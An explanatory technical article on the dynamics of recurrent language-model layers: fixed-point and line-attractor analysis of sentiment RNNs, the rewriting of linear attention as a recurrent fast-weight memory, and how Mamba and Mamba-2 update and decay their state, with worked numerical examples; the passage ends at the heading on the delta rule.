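# Fixed-point and attractor analysis of linear attention and state-space models

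## Recurrent networks, softmax attention and the method of fixed points

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they differ in how they store information about earlier tokens. A standard transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, keeps a record of every earlier token and uses the whole record to process each new one. Other models carry a fixed-size set of numbers, called the hidden state, from one token to the next and update it at each step. The recurrent neural networks (RNNs) that preceded the transformer worked this way, and two newer kinds of layer do too. Linear attention is a variant of attention that sums the past into a fixed-size state, and a state-space model (SSM) updates its hidden state by a linear rule. Mamba and RWKV are well-known language models built on such layers, and hybrid models combine them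 with standard attention.

Anything that repeatedly updates a fixed-size state is a dynamical system, and one of the oldest ways to understand such a system is to find its fixed points, the states that an update leaves unchanged. In the 2010s researchers applied this method to trained recurrent networks, and in several cases they could explain fairly precisely how a network stored what it had read. The method did not transfer to transformers. Recurrent layers are now back in language models, so it makes sense again to ask where the hidden state settles and which parts of it fade slowly. It is less clear whether the answers are also relevant to standard transformers.

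### One map, or a growing record

At each token a recurrent network applies the same function F to its old hidden state and the new input:

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the vector for token t, and h_t is the hidden state after that token, often a few hundred numbers. F contains the trained weights and is the same at every token. Everything the network retains about a text has to fit in h_t. In a classifier, a linear readout y = W h_T + b turns the last hidden state into one score per class. The common architectures differ in the formula for F. A vanilla RNN multiplies the old state and the input by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a squashing function to the sum. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the UGRNN (update gate RNN) add gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state is kept at each step.

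Softmax attention, the operation inside a standard transformer, treats the past as something to look up. For each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors, and it stores the key and the value. The store is the key-value cache. To process token t, the layer compares the query of t with every key so far, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

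weight of token i = exp(query_t · key_i) / Σ_j exp(query_t · key_j)

output_t = Σ_i (weight of token i) × value_i

Practical versions also scale the products by a constant. Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials gives the softmax function. Nothing in this operation overwrites an earlier entry, so token 3 is as available at token 5,000 as it was at token 4. However, the cache grows with every token. If keys and values have 128 entries each, it gains 256 numbers per token, reaching 256,000 after a thousand tokens and 25.6 million after a hundred thousand, while a recurrent network's h stays the same length. Some forms of attention can be rewritten as a recurrence with a fixed-size state, but ordinary softmax attention cannot.

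Both kinds of network stack their operations in layers. In a transformer every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the step from one block of layers to the next as

x^(ℓ+1) = x^ℓ + f^ℓ(x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ holds the residual-stream vectors of all tokens after block ℓ, and f^ℓ contains an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token by itself. The superscript on f will matter later: every block has weights of its own.

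### Eigenvalues as memory spans

If F only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A, it changes the direction of most vectors but only scales the eigenvectors of A, each by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. After k tokens, the component of the state along an eigenvector has been multiplied by λ^k. Over ten tokens, this component shrinks to about a thousandth of its size if λ = 0.5, stays the same if λ = 1, and grows about 2.6-fold if λ = 1.1. A negative eigenvalue flips the component's sign at each step. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and rotate the state within a plane. In all these cases, a component decays if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1, which correspond to λ lying inside or outside the unit circle in the complex plane.

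It is often easier to think in tokens. The time constant

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

is the number of tokens after which a decaying component has shrunk to about 37 per cent of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a τ of about 9.5 tokens, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 about 1,000. These eigenvalues look almost alike on a plot, but for a network that reads reviews of a couple of hundred words, 0.9 means losing the previous sentence and 0.999 means still holding the first one.

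Eigenvalues are defined for matrices, but the F of an LSTM is a nonlinear function that saturates and behaves differently in different regions of the state space. The method of fixed points finds regions where a matrix still describes F well.

### Searching for fixed points

The standard method comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). A network's state doesn't settle while each token x_t changes it, so the analyst holds the input x constant, usually at the zero vector, and studies how the state evolves under repeated application of F. A fixed point is a state h* for which F(h*, x) = h*.

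One could simply run the network until it stops moving, but that finds only the stable fixed points. Running the dynamics backwards finds the points that repel in every direction. Neither trick finds the mixed cases, and these turned out to do much of the work. Sussillo and Barak therefore made the search a minimisation problem. For a network that advances in discrete steps, the quantity to minimise is

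q(h) = |h − F(h, x)|²

up to a constant factor. This is a squared speed: it measures how far one update moves the state. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. An optimiser adjusts h, with the weights left as they are, until q is as small as it will go. (The original networks ran in continuous time, where q is half the squared velocity; the same technique applies to discrete networks without difficulty.)

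Because q has many separate minima, the search has to start from many points, usually states that the network visits while doing its task. This keeps the search in the region that matters for behaviour, but it also means that the method may miss some minima.

Searches that end with q at zero, to within numerical tolerance, have found a fixed point. Others end at a slow point, where q is small but positive and the state drifts very little per step. Slow points are worth keeping, as Sussillo and Barak show with a system of two variables and one adjustable parameter. As the parameter rises, two fixed points approach each other, merge and vanish. A local minimum of q remains where they met, and trajectories still funnel through it and slow down on the way. Slow points also matter because no realistic task needs infinite memory. A state that takes 10,000 tokens to drift noticeably is effectively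 fixed for a network that reads 200, so the cut-off between slow and fast has to come from the task.

Around each point that survives, the analyst replaces F by its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. This is linearisation. Write Δh for the distance of the state from h*, and let the input vary a little around zero again. Then

Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_(t−1) + J_inp x_t

where J_rec contains the derivatives of F with respect to the hidden state and J_inp those with respect to the input. At a slow point a small constant drift comes on top. The approximation holds in the region where the linear term outweighs both that drift and the curvature of F.

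The eigenvalues of J_rec determine how the state behaves near h*. If all of them lie inside the unit circle, every small disturbance dies away and h* is an attractor. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network ends up there. If some eigenvalues lie inside the circle and some outside, h* is a saddle, and nearby states move toward it along most directions and away from it along a few. Saddles typically sit on the borders between basins. A line attractor is a line of fixed or slow points where the eigenvalue for the direction along the line is close to 1 and the rest are well inside the circle. The state returns to the line if pushed off it but stays where it is left if pushed along it, so its position on the line can store a continuous quantity. More generally, a set that the state approaches quickly and moves along slowly is called a slow manifold, which can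 also be a plane or a curved sheet.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear approximation is qualitatively right near a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1 (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*). A perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue, so the theorem does not apply to the structures that matter most for memory. For these, one has to compare the linear approximation with the network's actual behavior.

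Sussillo and Barak made such comparisons on small tasks. In one, a network of 1,000 units had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input lines, which makes eight possible memories. The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were attractors, one per memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions each and no evident function. Sussillo and Barak then raised the strength of an input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments to check that the saddles took part in switching between memories. As the pulse grew stronger, the state passed closer to a saddle, until at a certain strength it switched to the other attractor.

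In another task, a network of 100 units had to output the average of its last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with only two true fixed points on it. Drift on the sheet was visible in simulations of 1,000 seconds, while a trial took about 30 seconds.

A third network had to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. The search used that input instead of zero and found a different fixed point for each frequency, none of which existed without the input. A fixed point is always defined for a particular input, even when that input is zero.

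All of these tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the technique would help with harder ones.

### What the method found in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested the method on a harder problem, language, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained recurrent networks with the four architectures described above to classify text as positive or negative, using three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and the 11,855 film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on held-out data.

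Their worked example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The activity of its individual units looks like noise, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in its hidden states across 1,000 test reviews. In an untrained network, the states spread over many more directions. Without input, the trained network came almost to rest within a few steps from any state they tried. They then searched for fixed points and found about 500 with q below 10⁻⁸. These points lay along a single curve, which ran in the direction that the readout uses to score a review as positive or negative.

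The eigenvalues were consistent with a line attractor. The slowest direction, which pointed along the curve, had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens. The next two had time constants of around 100 tokens, and the rest had shorter ones. Since the average Yelp review has about 175 words, only a handful of directions could carry information from the start of a review to its end.

How does a word move the state? Each eigenvalue λ_a of J_rec comes with two vectors. The left eigenvector ℓ_a measures how much of an incoming push lands on that component, and the right eigenvector r_a is the direction in which the push then moves the state. In the linear account, a word x that stands k tokens before the end of the review contributes

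Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

to the final hidden state. For most components λ_a^k soon shrinks to almost nothing. For the slowest it stays near 1, so what is left of the word is roughly r_1 (ℓ_1 · J_inp x), wherever in the review the word stood. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the number ℓ_1 · J_inp x for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. Positive and negative words gave sizeable values of opposite sign and neutral words gave values near zero, and this held at fixed points all along the line. So "delicious" moves the state a notch towards one end, "mediocre" a notch towards the other, and "the" leaves it about where it was. The network keeps a running tally of good and bad words, and the position on the line is the tally.

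They found much the same arrangement across architectures and datasets, except that the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation in its hidden states.

This linearised account describes the mechanism convincingly but is much weaker as a replacement for the network. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM's next state with the one predicted by the linearisation at the nearest fixed point, the error was around 10 per cent for a single step. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. This happened because a nonlinear network was approximated by its derivatives and the approximation was then run for a whole review. Linearity itself was not the cause, since a linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM.

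A second limit shows up in the accuracies. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one learned weight per word and ignores word order, does openly what the line attractor does in hidden form. The table gives its test accuracy in per cent and then the lead or deficit of each network in percentage points, worked out from the accuracies that Maheswaranathan and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Bag of words (%) | LSTM | GRU | UGRNN | Vanilla RNN |
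|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37 | +1.68 | +2.47 | +2.30 | −0.41 |
| IMDB | 88.53 | −1.60 | −1.67 | −0.57 | −1.45 |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.74 | +0.35 | +0.51 | −2.00 | −1.65 |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat every recurrent network. On Yelp, the gated networks beat it by about two points, a difference that word counts cannot explain.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, addressed those two points. When they shuffled the words of the test reviews, accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, close to the bag-of-words level, which confirmed that the gated networks make some use of word order. In a GRU trained on Yelp, words such as "not" and "extremely" push the hidden state away from the line attractor, and it takes five to ten tokens to relax back. While the state is displaced, J_inp has different values,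 so the next words have different effects. After "not", for example, positive and negative words both count for less. Two directions captured 96 per cent of the variation among these displacements. Removing those directions from the state at every step disrupted the handling of context, but the network still tallied the sentiment of individual words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also added fading modifier effects of this kind to the bag-of-words model, along with extra weight for the beginnings and ends of reviews. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84.

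Later uses of the method could miss effects like those in that follow-up. The displacements did not appear in the two directions of greatest variance, and the analysis of fixed points alone had missed them. The researchers found them only because they knew from the accuracy figures that something was missing and looked for changes in J_inp.

With more than two classes, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to sort news articles and encyclopedia entries into categories. With three categories, the slow points filled a rough triangle with one corner per category, and there were two slow eigenvalues, one for each dimension of the triangle. With N categories, the slow points filled the (N−1)-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. The shape has one dimension fewer than the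 number of categories because only the relative scores matter. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found a different pattern in small networks that sort voice-assistant requests into seven intents. Searching from over 25,000 starting states, they found scattered attractors and saddles, in numbers that varied with the network's architecture and size. A GRU with 16 hidden units had three attractors and four saddles, while a vanilla RNN with 10 hidden units had five attractors and sixteen saddles. None of the networks they list had as many attractors as intents, so each intent could not have had its own attractor.

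### Why softmax transformers did not fit

The fixed-point search requires a single map that can be applied repeatedly, taking each state to another state of the same kind. A softmax transformer has two candidates for this map, but neither works as it stands.

One can treat the layers of a residual network as time steps, because the dimension of the residual stream stays constant and the formula x^(ℓ+1) = x^ℓ + f^ℓ(x^ℓ) looks like a recurrence. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. But f^ℓ has different weights in each layer, so layer 6 may change a point that layer 5 leaves unchanged. Farid puts the number of layers at between 6 and about 100, too few for concepts that describe long-run behaviour, and recommends finite-time versions instead.

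Alternatively, one could follow the model from token to token, as with an RNN. The state is then the key-value cache, which grows with each token. The expression h − F(h, x) is undefined here because it subtracts lists of different lengths. No cache can equal its successor, so there are no fixed points in the ordinary sense. Theorists can get around this by describing the cache in a way that does not depend on its length. For instance, *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) represents the cache by the statistical distribution of its vectors. This distribution is a different object from the hidden state of an RNN and needs its own treatment.

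Looped transformers send the residual stream through the same layers several times, which removes the obstacle of changing weights. They sometimes have fixed points over depth. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that in a 150-million-parameter model trained with a randomly varying number of rounds, the change per round shrank by a factor of about 0.61 each time, reaching 0.014 per cent at round 32. A model trained with a fixed number of rounds cycled through four states instead of settling. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) proves that if the looped block is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together, it has exactly one fixed point and the keys and values converge along with the state. It adds that a trained loop is not guaranteed to be a contraction.

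In these results, convergence over depth means that the loop has finished processing the current token. It does not show what the model will retain ten tokens later, although such results are easily mistaken for results about memory. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) shows that when a transformer updates a running state as tokens arrive, each update shifts the state into a higher layer, and making the model deeper by looping does not stop the shift.

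"Time" can therefore mean several things in a language model. It can mean the sequence of tokens read, over which the model updates its state in response to outside input. It can mean the sequence of layers, over which the text stays fixed while its representation changes. It can also mean the sequence of tokens generated, over which the model's own output becomes its next input. Generation can have attractors too, such as when a model gets stuck repeating one phrase, and Farid analyses escape from this repetition with the mathematics of a particle leaving a potential well. Farid also counts training as a kind of time, with the weights as the state. A recurrent model that generates text moves along the first three axes at once, and a claim about fixed points on one of them does not carry over to the others without an argument. In what follows, unqualified "state" means the state over tokens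 read.

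## Rewriting linear attention as a recurrent network

Softmax attention needs a growing cache because a layer cannot compute exp(query · key) without both vectors, so it has to keep every old key for later queries. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas et al., 2020) replaces the exponential with a similarity function that splits into a query part and a key part. The layer can then keep a running sum of the key parts instead of storing each key.

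### The derivation

Write q_t, k_t and v_t for the query, key and value of token t (this q_t has nothing to do with the squared speed q(h) of the fixed-point search). The two softmax formulas given earlier then combine into

o_t = Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i) v_i / Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i)

where both sums run over the tokens i = 1 to t. Other non-negative measures of similarity can take the place of the exponential. Katharopoulos and colleagues use φ(q) · φ(k), where the feature map φ turns one vector into another:

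o_t = Σ_i (φ(q_t) · φ(k_i)) v_i / Σ_i φ(q_t) · φ(k_i)

Since φ(q_t) is the same in every term, it can move outside both sums. In the denominator this is ordinary factoring. The numerator takes one more step: the number φ(q_t) · φ(k_i) times the vector v_i equals φ(q_t)ᵀ times the matrix φ(k_i) v_iᵀ. That matrix is an outer product, and its entry in row a and column b is entry a of φ(k_i) times entry b of v_i. With the output written as a row, this gives

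o_tᵀ = φ(q_t)ᵀ [Σ_i φ(k_i) v_iᵀ] / φ(q_t) · [Σ_i φ(k_i)]

Neither bracket contains the query. Call the first one S_t and the second one z_t. Both are running sums that start at zero, so the layer can compute them from their previous values:

S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ

z_t = z_(t−1) + φ(k_t)

o_tᵀ = φ(q_t)ᵀ S_t / (φ(q_t) · z_t)

These equations define a recurrent network whose hidden state consists of the matrix S_t and the normaliser vector z_t. The first two lines are the map F, and the third is the readout. The old and new states have the same shape, so their difference is defined, which it is not for a key-value cache.

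If keys and values have d entries each and φ keeps the length of a vector, the state contains d² + d numbers. Most layers run several of these operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that a layer with H heads therefore has a state of H(d² + d) numbers. For d = 128, that is 16,512 numbers per head, which a softmax cache exceeds at the 65th token. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads and d = 64 would carry about 1.6 million numbers in total. This state is fixed in size but thousands of times larger than that of a typical LSTM.

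The layer can also compute its outputs without recurrence. During training the whole text is available, so the hardware can calculate every φ(q_t) · φ(k_i) at once, set the entries where token i comes after token t to zero, and multiply the resulting table by the values. These are the same sums with the terms grouped differently, so the outputs agree up to rounding. The work in the parallel form grows with the square of the text's length, whereas the recurrent form takes the same amount of work for every token. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes how training code usually combines the two forms by splitting the text into chunks. An LSTM can't be computed in parallel this way, because its gates at each step depend on the state from the step before.

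One can therefore train a model in the parallel form and study its hidden states in the recurrent form without approximation. The layer's own update is linear, whereas the sentiment studies used a linear update to approximate the LSTM.

### Three tokens and a repeated key

For example, if three tokens have two-dimensional keys and scalar values, and the feature map is the identity, φ(x) = x, then the state S is a vector of two numbers.

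| Token | Key | Value | S afterwards | z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | (2, 5) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 4 | (6, 5) | (2, 1) |

Multiplying the query (1, 0) by S now gives 6, and dividing by the query's product with z, which is 2, gives 3. In the parallel form, the query's similarities to the three keys are 1, 0 and 1. The weighted sum of the values is 2 + 4 = 6 and the similarities add up to 2, so the result is also 3.

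So the layer returns either the sum or the average of everything written under a key. If the text first sets a variable to 2 and later changes it to 4, the right answer is 4, but the layer returns 6 or 3. No readout could recover the 4 from this state, because writing 4 and then 2, or 3 both times, would have left the same S and z.

No query can single out the 4 with softmax attention either, because identical keys always get identical weights. The query (1, 0) returns about 3.3, a little more than 3 because the key (0, 1) still gets some weight. The two kinds of attention differ more when keys are similar but not identical. If the text has stored 2 under (1, 0) and 10 under (0.8, 0.6), both linear attention with its normaliser and softmax attention return about 5.6 for the query (1, 0), a blend of the two values. If the query is twenty times as long, the factor cancels in linear attention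 and the answer stays at 5.6, but the exponential magnifies the difference between the keys and the softmax answer drops to 2.1. Irie and Gershman attribute the advantage of softmax to this sharp retrieval, and point out that without it, a cache that grows forever can do no more than a fixed-size matrix.

The example also shows why the feature map matters. The query (1, −2) has similarities of 1, −2 and 1 to the three keys in the table. These add up to zero, so the normalised output is undefined. Katharopoulos and colleagues avoid this with a map that makes every entry positive by turning x into x + 1 if x is above zero and into eˣ otherwise. The weights are then positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

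With positive features, every token adds something positive to z, so the normaliser grows for as long as the text continues. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out this problem in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. Several later models drop the normaliser, so their hidden state is S alone. Irie and Gershman consider the normaliser unnecessary in practice.

### The state as a set of fast weights

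Without the normaliser, the readout is o_tᵀ = φ(q_t)ᵀ S_t, which is what a one-layer linear neural network with weights S_t computes. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber therefore describe linear attention as two networks. The "slow" network consists of the trained matrices that turn a token into its query, key and value, and it is fixed after training. The "fast" network is S, which the slow network updates at every token. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed systems of this type in the early 1990s, and with an additive update they match unnormalised linear attention exactly. A slow network that had to produce all d² fast weights at each token would be impractically large. The outer product avoids this by using only two vectors of length d to specify a change to the whole matrix.

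On this reading S is an associative memory, which stores pairs and returns a value when given its key. It is easy to work out how well it does so. Suppose that all keys have length 1 and that φ(x) = x. Querying with the key k_j then returns

k_jᵀ S = v_jᵀ + Σ_(i≠j) (k_j · k_i) v_iᵀ

The first term is the value paired with k_j. The rest is interference from the other pairs, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with k_j. The interference vanishes if all keys are orthogonal, but in d dimensions at most d keys can be orthogonal, so some must overlap once there are more than d.

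Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber tested this limit by having linear attention store and retrieve key-value pairs. With 64-dimensional keys, it began to make errors at around 60 pairs. In a second test, they assigned new values to keys already in use, as in the three-token example, and the additive update failed. Later models deal with this problem through decay, gates or the delta rule, which removes the old value before writing the new one.

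The fast-weight reading also gives the hidden state a structure that the h of an LSTM lacks. One axis of the matrix S corresponds to the keys and the other to the values, so a change to the state along some direction means that certain queries will return something different.

### Gated networks that learn attention

So far a form of attention has turned out to be a recurrent network. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, asked the converse: can recurrent networks that nobody designed as attention carry out linear attention, and does training lead them to it? They worked mainly with a simplified gated network,

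h_t = λ ⊙ h_(t−1) + (A x_t) ⊙ (B x_t)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each number in λ sets how much one neuron keeps of its old value, so these numbers are the eigenvalues of the update. The readout multiplies two linear functions of h_t in the same way and then adds up the products.

Zucchet and colleagues give weights that turn this network into a linear-attention layer with no feature map or normaliser. They set λ = 1 for d² neurons. Each of these adds the product of one key entry and one value entry to its running total, so together they hold S. Another d neurons have λ = 0, so they keep nothing from earlier tokens and hold only the current query. The readout multiplies the entries of S by the matching entries of the query and sums the results. The total of d² + d neurons matches the earlier count only by coincidence, because the last d numbers here hold the query instead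 of a normaliser.

The network can be smaller if the value matrix is invertible. The output depends on the key and query matrices only through their product, so we can set the keys equal to the values without changing what the layer does. S is then symmetric, so d(d + 1)/2 neurons are enough to store it.

Zucchet and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons to imitate a linear-attention layer with random weights and d = 4, which it did almost perfectly. They could then remove 86 neurons without affecting the output. Of the remaining 14, ten had λ = 1 and four had λ = 0, exactly as in the smaller version. The polynomials that the network and the layer compute also matched closely, so the agreement extends beyond the training inputs. Training found this solution reliably only when the network had about twice as many neurons as the solution uses.

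Results for the standard architectures were mixed. The LRU (linear recurrent unit) in the table is a recurrent layer with a linear state update and a gated output.

| Network | Layers it needs to implement linear attention | Result of training it to imitate linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified gated network | 1 | Found the solution |
| LRU | 2 | Imitated much better once it had an input gate as well |
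| LSTM | 1 | Did not find the solution |
| GRU | Impossible with any number | Did about as well as the LSTM |
| Mamba | 1 | Not part of the comparison |

The GRU fails because it cannot multiply a key by a value without its old state interfering. Multiplication also matters in the other networks, where imitation became much worse when Zucchet and colleagues replaced the gates with an ordinary small network of the same size.

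Imitating an attention layer is an artificial goal, so they also trained the simplified gated network on a task that does not involve attention. Given 12 examples of an unknown linear function, the network had to predict the output for a new input. One method is to start with the function's weights at zero and take a single step of gradient descent. The resulting weights are proportional to Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ, where x_i and y_i are the example inputs and outputs. This is a linear-attention state with inputs as keys and outputs as values, and earlier work had found that linear-attention layers learn this method. The gated network learned it too. Its loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best possible single step, and the functions computed by the two had almost the same coefficients.

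Zucchet and colleagues' third task was associative recall, which Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) use in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to compare SSMs with attention. After reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, a model should answer 2. Zucchet and colleagues describe the algorithm their networks learned as similar to linear attention, but the simplified network learned a different solution that needed far fewer neurons. It kept one memory neuron for each possible answer and stored in it a code for the matching key. A variant with a different output gate came closer to linear attention but still did not compute the same function.

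Networks also do not need to resemble attention to do well on such tasks. The GRU, which cannot implement linear attention, predicted the unknown function better than the other architectures. Imitating attention with the construction takes on the order of d⁴ parameters, whereas the attention layer itself has 3d². Networks can use fewer if the attention matrices are simple enough. Zucchet and colleagues saw this in their networks, but they leave open whether attention in real models is that simple.

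### Where the equivalence stops

The parallel and recurrent forms of a linear-attention layer are exactly equivalent for any weights, trained or not. The relation to gated networks is weaker, because gated networks can implement linear attention but the reverse is not generally true. Plain linear attention adds to its state without decay, so it cannot reproduce a neuron with λ = 0.9. Zucchet and colleagues show that it can once its state decays.

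This rewriting does not turn a trained softmax transformer into a recurrent network with a fixed-size state, although the title *Transformers are RNNs* may suggest that it does. Replacing the exponential with a feature map in a trained model changes the outputs, just as the query in the three-token example returned 3.3 in one case and 3 in the other. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that their formulas cover softmax in theory, but only with an infinite-dimensional feature map. Finite maps can approximate softmax using random features, but Irie and Gershman report that these approximations do not perform well in practice.

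For models trained with linear attention from the start, the evidence depends on the task. Katharopoulos and colleagues found that their linear transformers performed similarly to softmax transformers on image generation and speech recognition, and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. Irie and Gershman, who also considered later work, conclude that this original version performs much worse than softmax attention.

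Ye and colleagues prove that some of the gap is inherent in the architecture. They study a chain of L lookups, in which each result determines where to look next. A transformer with L + 1 softmax layers can solve this task, but one with L − 1 softmax layers cannot, even with 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers after each of them. For two lookups, three softmax layers are enough, while one softmax layer followed by 4,096 linear ones is not. However, the proof assumes that the model is tiny relative to the text. In the two-lookup case, the number of heads times their dimension times the bits per number must not exceed the 1,024th root of the text's length, and no real text is long enough for that.

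## How Mamba, RWKV and DeltaNet update their state

Plain linear attention never removes anything from its state, which is why the three-token example returned 6 when the right answer was 4. Later recurrent layers differ mainly in how they get rid of old content. Their updates all have the form

S_t = A_t S_(t−1) + write_t

where A_t is the transition matrix and the write is usually k_t v_tᵀ, the outer product of a key and a value. In plain linear attention A_t is the identity matrix I, so all its eigenvalues are 1.

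The eigenvalues of A_t determine whether components of the old state stay the same, shrink, change sign or rotate at token t. An eigenvalue of 0 removes a component, so the new value replaces it.

### S4 and the step size

State-space models started from a differential equation that engineers use for physical systems. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write it as

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

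y(t) = Cᵀ h(t)

where the input x(t) and the output y(t) are single numbers, h(t) is the hidden state and h′(t) is its rate of change. In this equation time is continuous, but text arrives one token at a time. Discretisation turns the equation into a rule that jumps from one token to the next. It introduces a step size Δ, the stretch of continuous time that one token stands for.

If there is no input and A is a single negative number a, the exact solution multiplies the state by e^(Δa) at each token, where Δ is the step size. The state therefore decays with a time constant of 1/(Δ|a|) tokens. With a = −1, the time constant is 100 tokens at Δ = 0.01 and 10 tokens at Δ = 0.1. At Δ = 2, only 13.5 per cent of the state remains after one token.

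The input also acts throughout the step, so its effect is an integral, which the layer has to approximate. The simplest way is to multiply the latest input by the length of the step:

h_t = e^(ΔA) h_(t−1) + Δ B x_t

The step size Δ now controls both how fast the state forgets the past and how much weight the current token gets. A large step increases both, while a small step leaves the state almost unchanged. Mamba and Mamba-2 both use this rule. Lahoti and colleagues point out that it began as a heuristic, and they supply the derivation it lacked.

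Other discretisations multiply the old state by a different factor. Forward Euler uses 1 + Δa, and the trapezoidal rule uses (1 + Δa/2)/(1 − Δa/2). For a = −1 and Δ = 0.1, these give 0.900 and 0.905, close to the exact 0.905. At Δ = 3 the exact factor is 0.05, but forward Euler gives −2, which makes the state grow without bound, and the trapezoidal rule gives −0.2. The exact factor, exp(Δa), is always positive for real a, so a layer that uses it can't flip the sign of the old state.

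S4, a layer from 2022, uses the trapezoidal rule. Its matrix A is complex, so components of the state can rotate as they fade. After training, A, B, C and Δ are the same for every token, so the state fades at the same rate whether the next token is a comma or a name.

### Mamba and Mamba-2

Mamba is called a selective SSM because it computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the current token. Its matrix A is fixed and diagonal, with negative real numbers on the diagonal. The transition matrix exp(Δ_t A) is also diagonal, so each entry of the state decays at its own rate. If a comma produces Δ_t = 0.001, an entry with a = −1 keeps 99.9 per cent of its old value, and the comma has almost no effect on it. If a paragraph break produces Δ_t = 5, the entry keeps less than 1 per cent. Mamba can therefore ignore some tokens and clear its state at others, which S4 can't do.

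Mamba-2 simplifies the transition to a single number per head, α_t = exp(Δ_t A_t), which lies between 0 and 1. Each head handles several input channels that share α_t and B_t, so their state vectors form a matrix. With Δ_t folded into the key, the update is

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

Here the key k is the B of the SSM equations, the value v is the input x, and the query q is C. All eigenvalues of the transition matrix α_t I are equal, so a token can shrink the old state but not change its direction. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-2 uses this somewhat less expressive transition to speed up training, because GPUs can then do most of the computation as matrix multiplications.

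### The duality of Mamba-2

Those matrix multiplications come from a second form of the same layer. Writing out the update for three tokens gives

S_3 = k_3 v_3ᵀ + α_3 k_2 v_2ᵀ + α_3 α_2 k_1 v_1ᵀ

so each pair has faded by the product of all the decays since it was written. Reading this state with a query gives

o_t = Σ_i (α_(i+1) ⋯ α_t) (q_t · k_i) v_i

This is linear attention without the normaliser, in which each similarity is multiplied by a decay factor. The factors form a table called the decay mask. For three tokens and a constant decay of 0.5, it looks like this:

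| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

In plain linear attention, every entry on or below the diagonal of Mamba-2's mask would be 1. Mamba-2 can therefore train in the same parallel form, with one extra multiplication by the mask.

*State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a post by the developers of Mamba-2, derives this equivalence from both sides. In any SSM, token i contributes to output t with the weight

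q_tᵀ A_t ⋯ A_(i+1) k_i

If the transition matrices are scalars, they factor out, leaving the plain product q_t · k_i. This is why the attention-like form is simple for Mamba-2 but not for Mamba.

With a decay of 0.5, the state in the three-token example goes from (2, 0) to (1, 5) and then to (4.5, 2.5). The query (1, 0) returns 4.5. The mask gives the same result, with 0.25 × 2 from token 1, nothing from token 2, whose key doesn't match, and 4 from token 3. This is much closer to the correct value of 4 than the 6 returned without decay. But the value under the key (0, 1) has dropped from 5 to 2.5, even though nothing in the text changed it. A stronger decay would bring the value under (1, 0) closer to 4 but reduce the value under (0, 1) even further.

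### The delta rule

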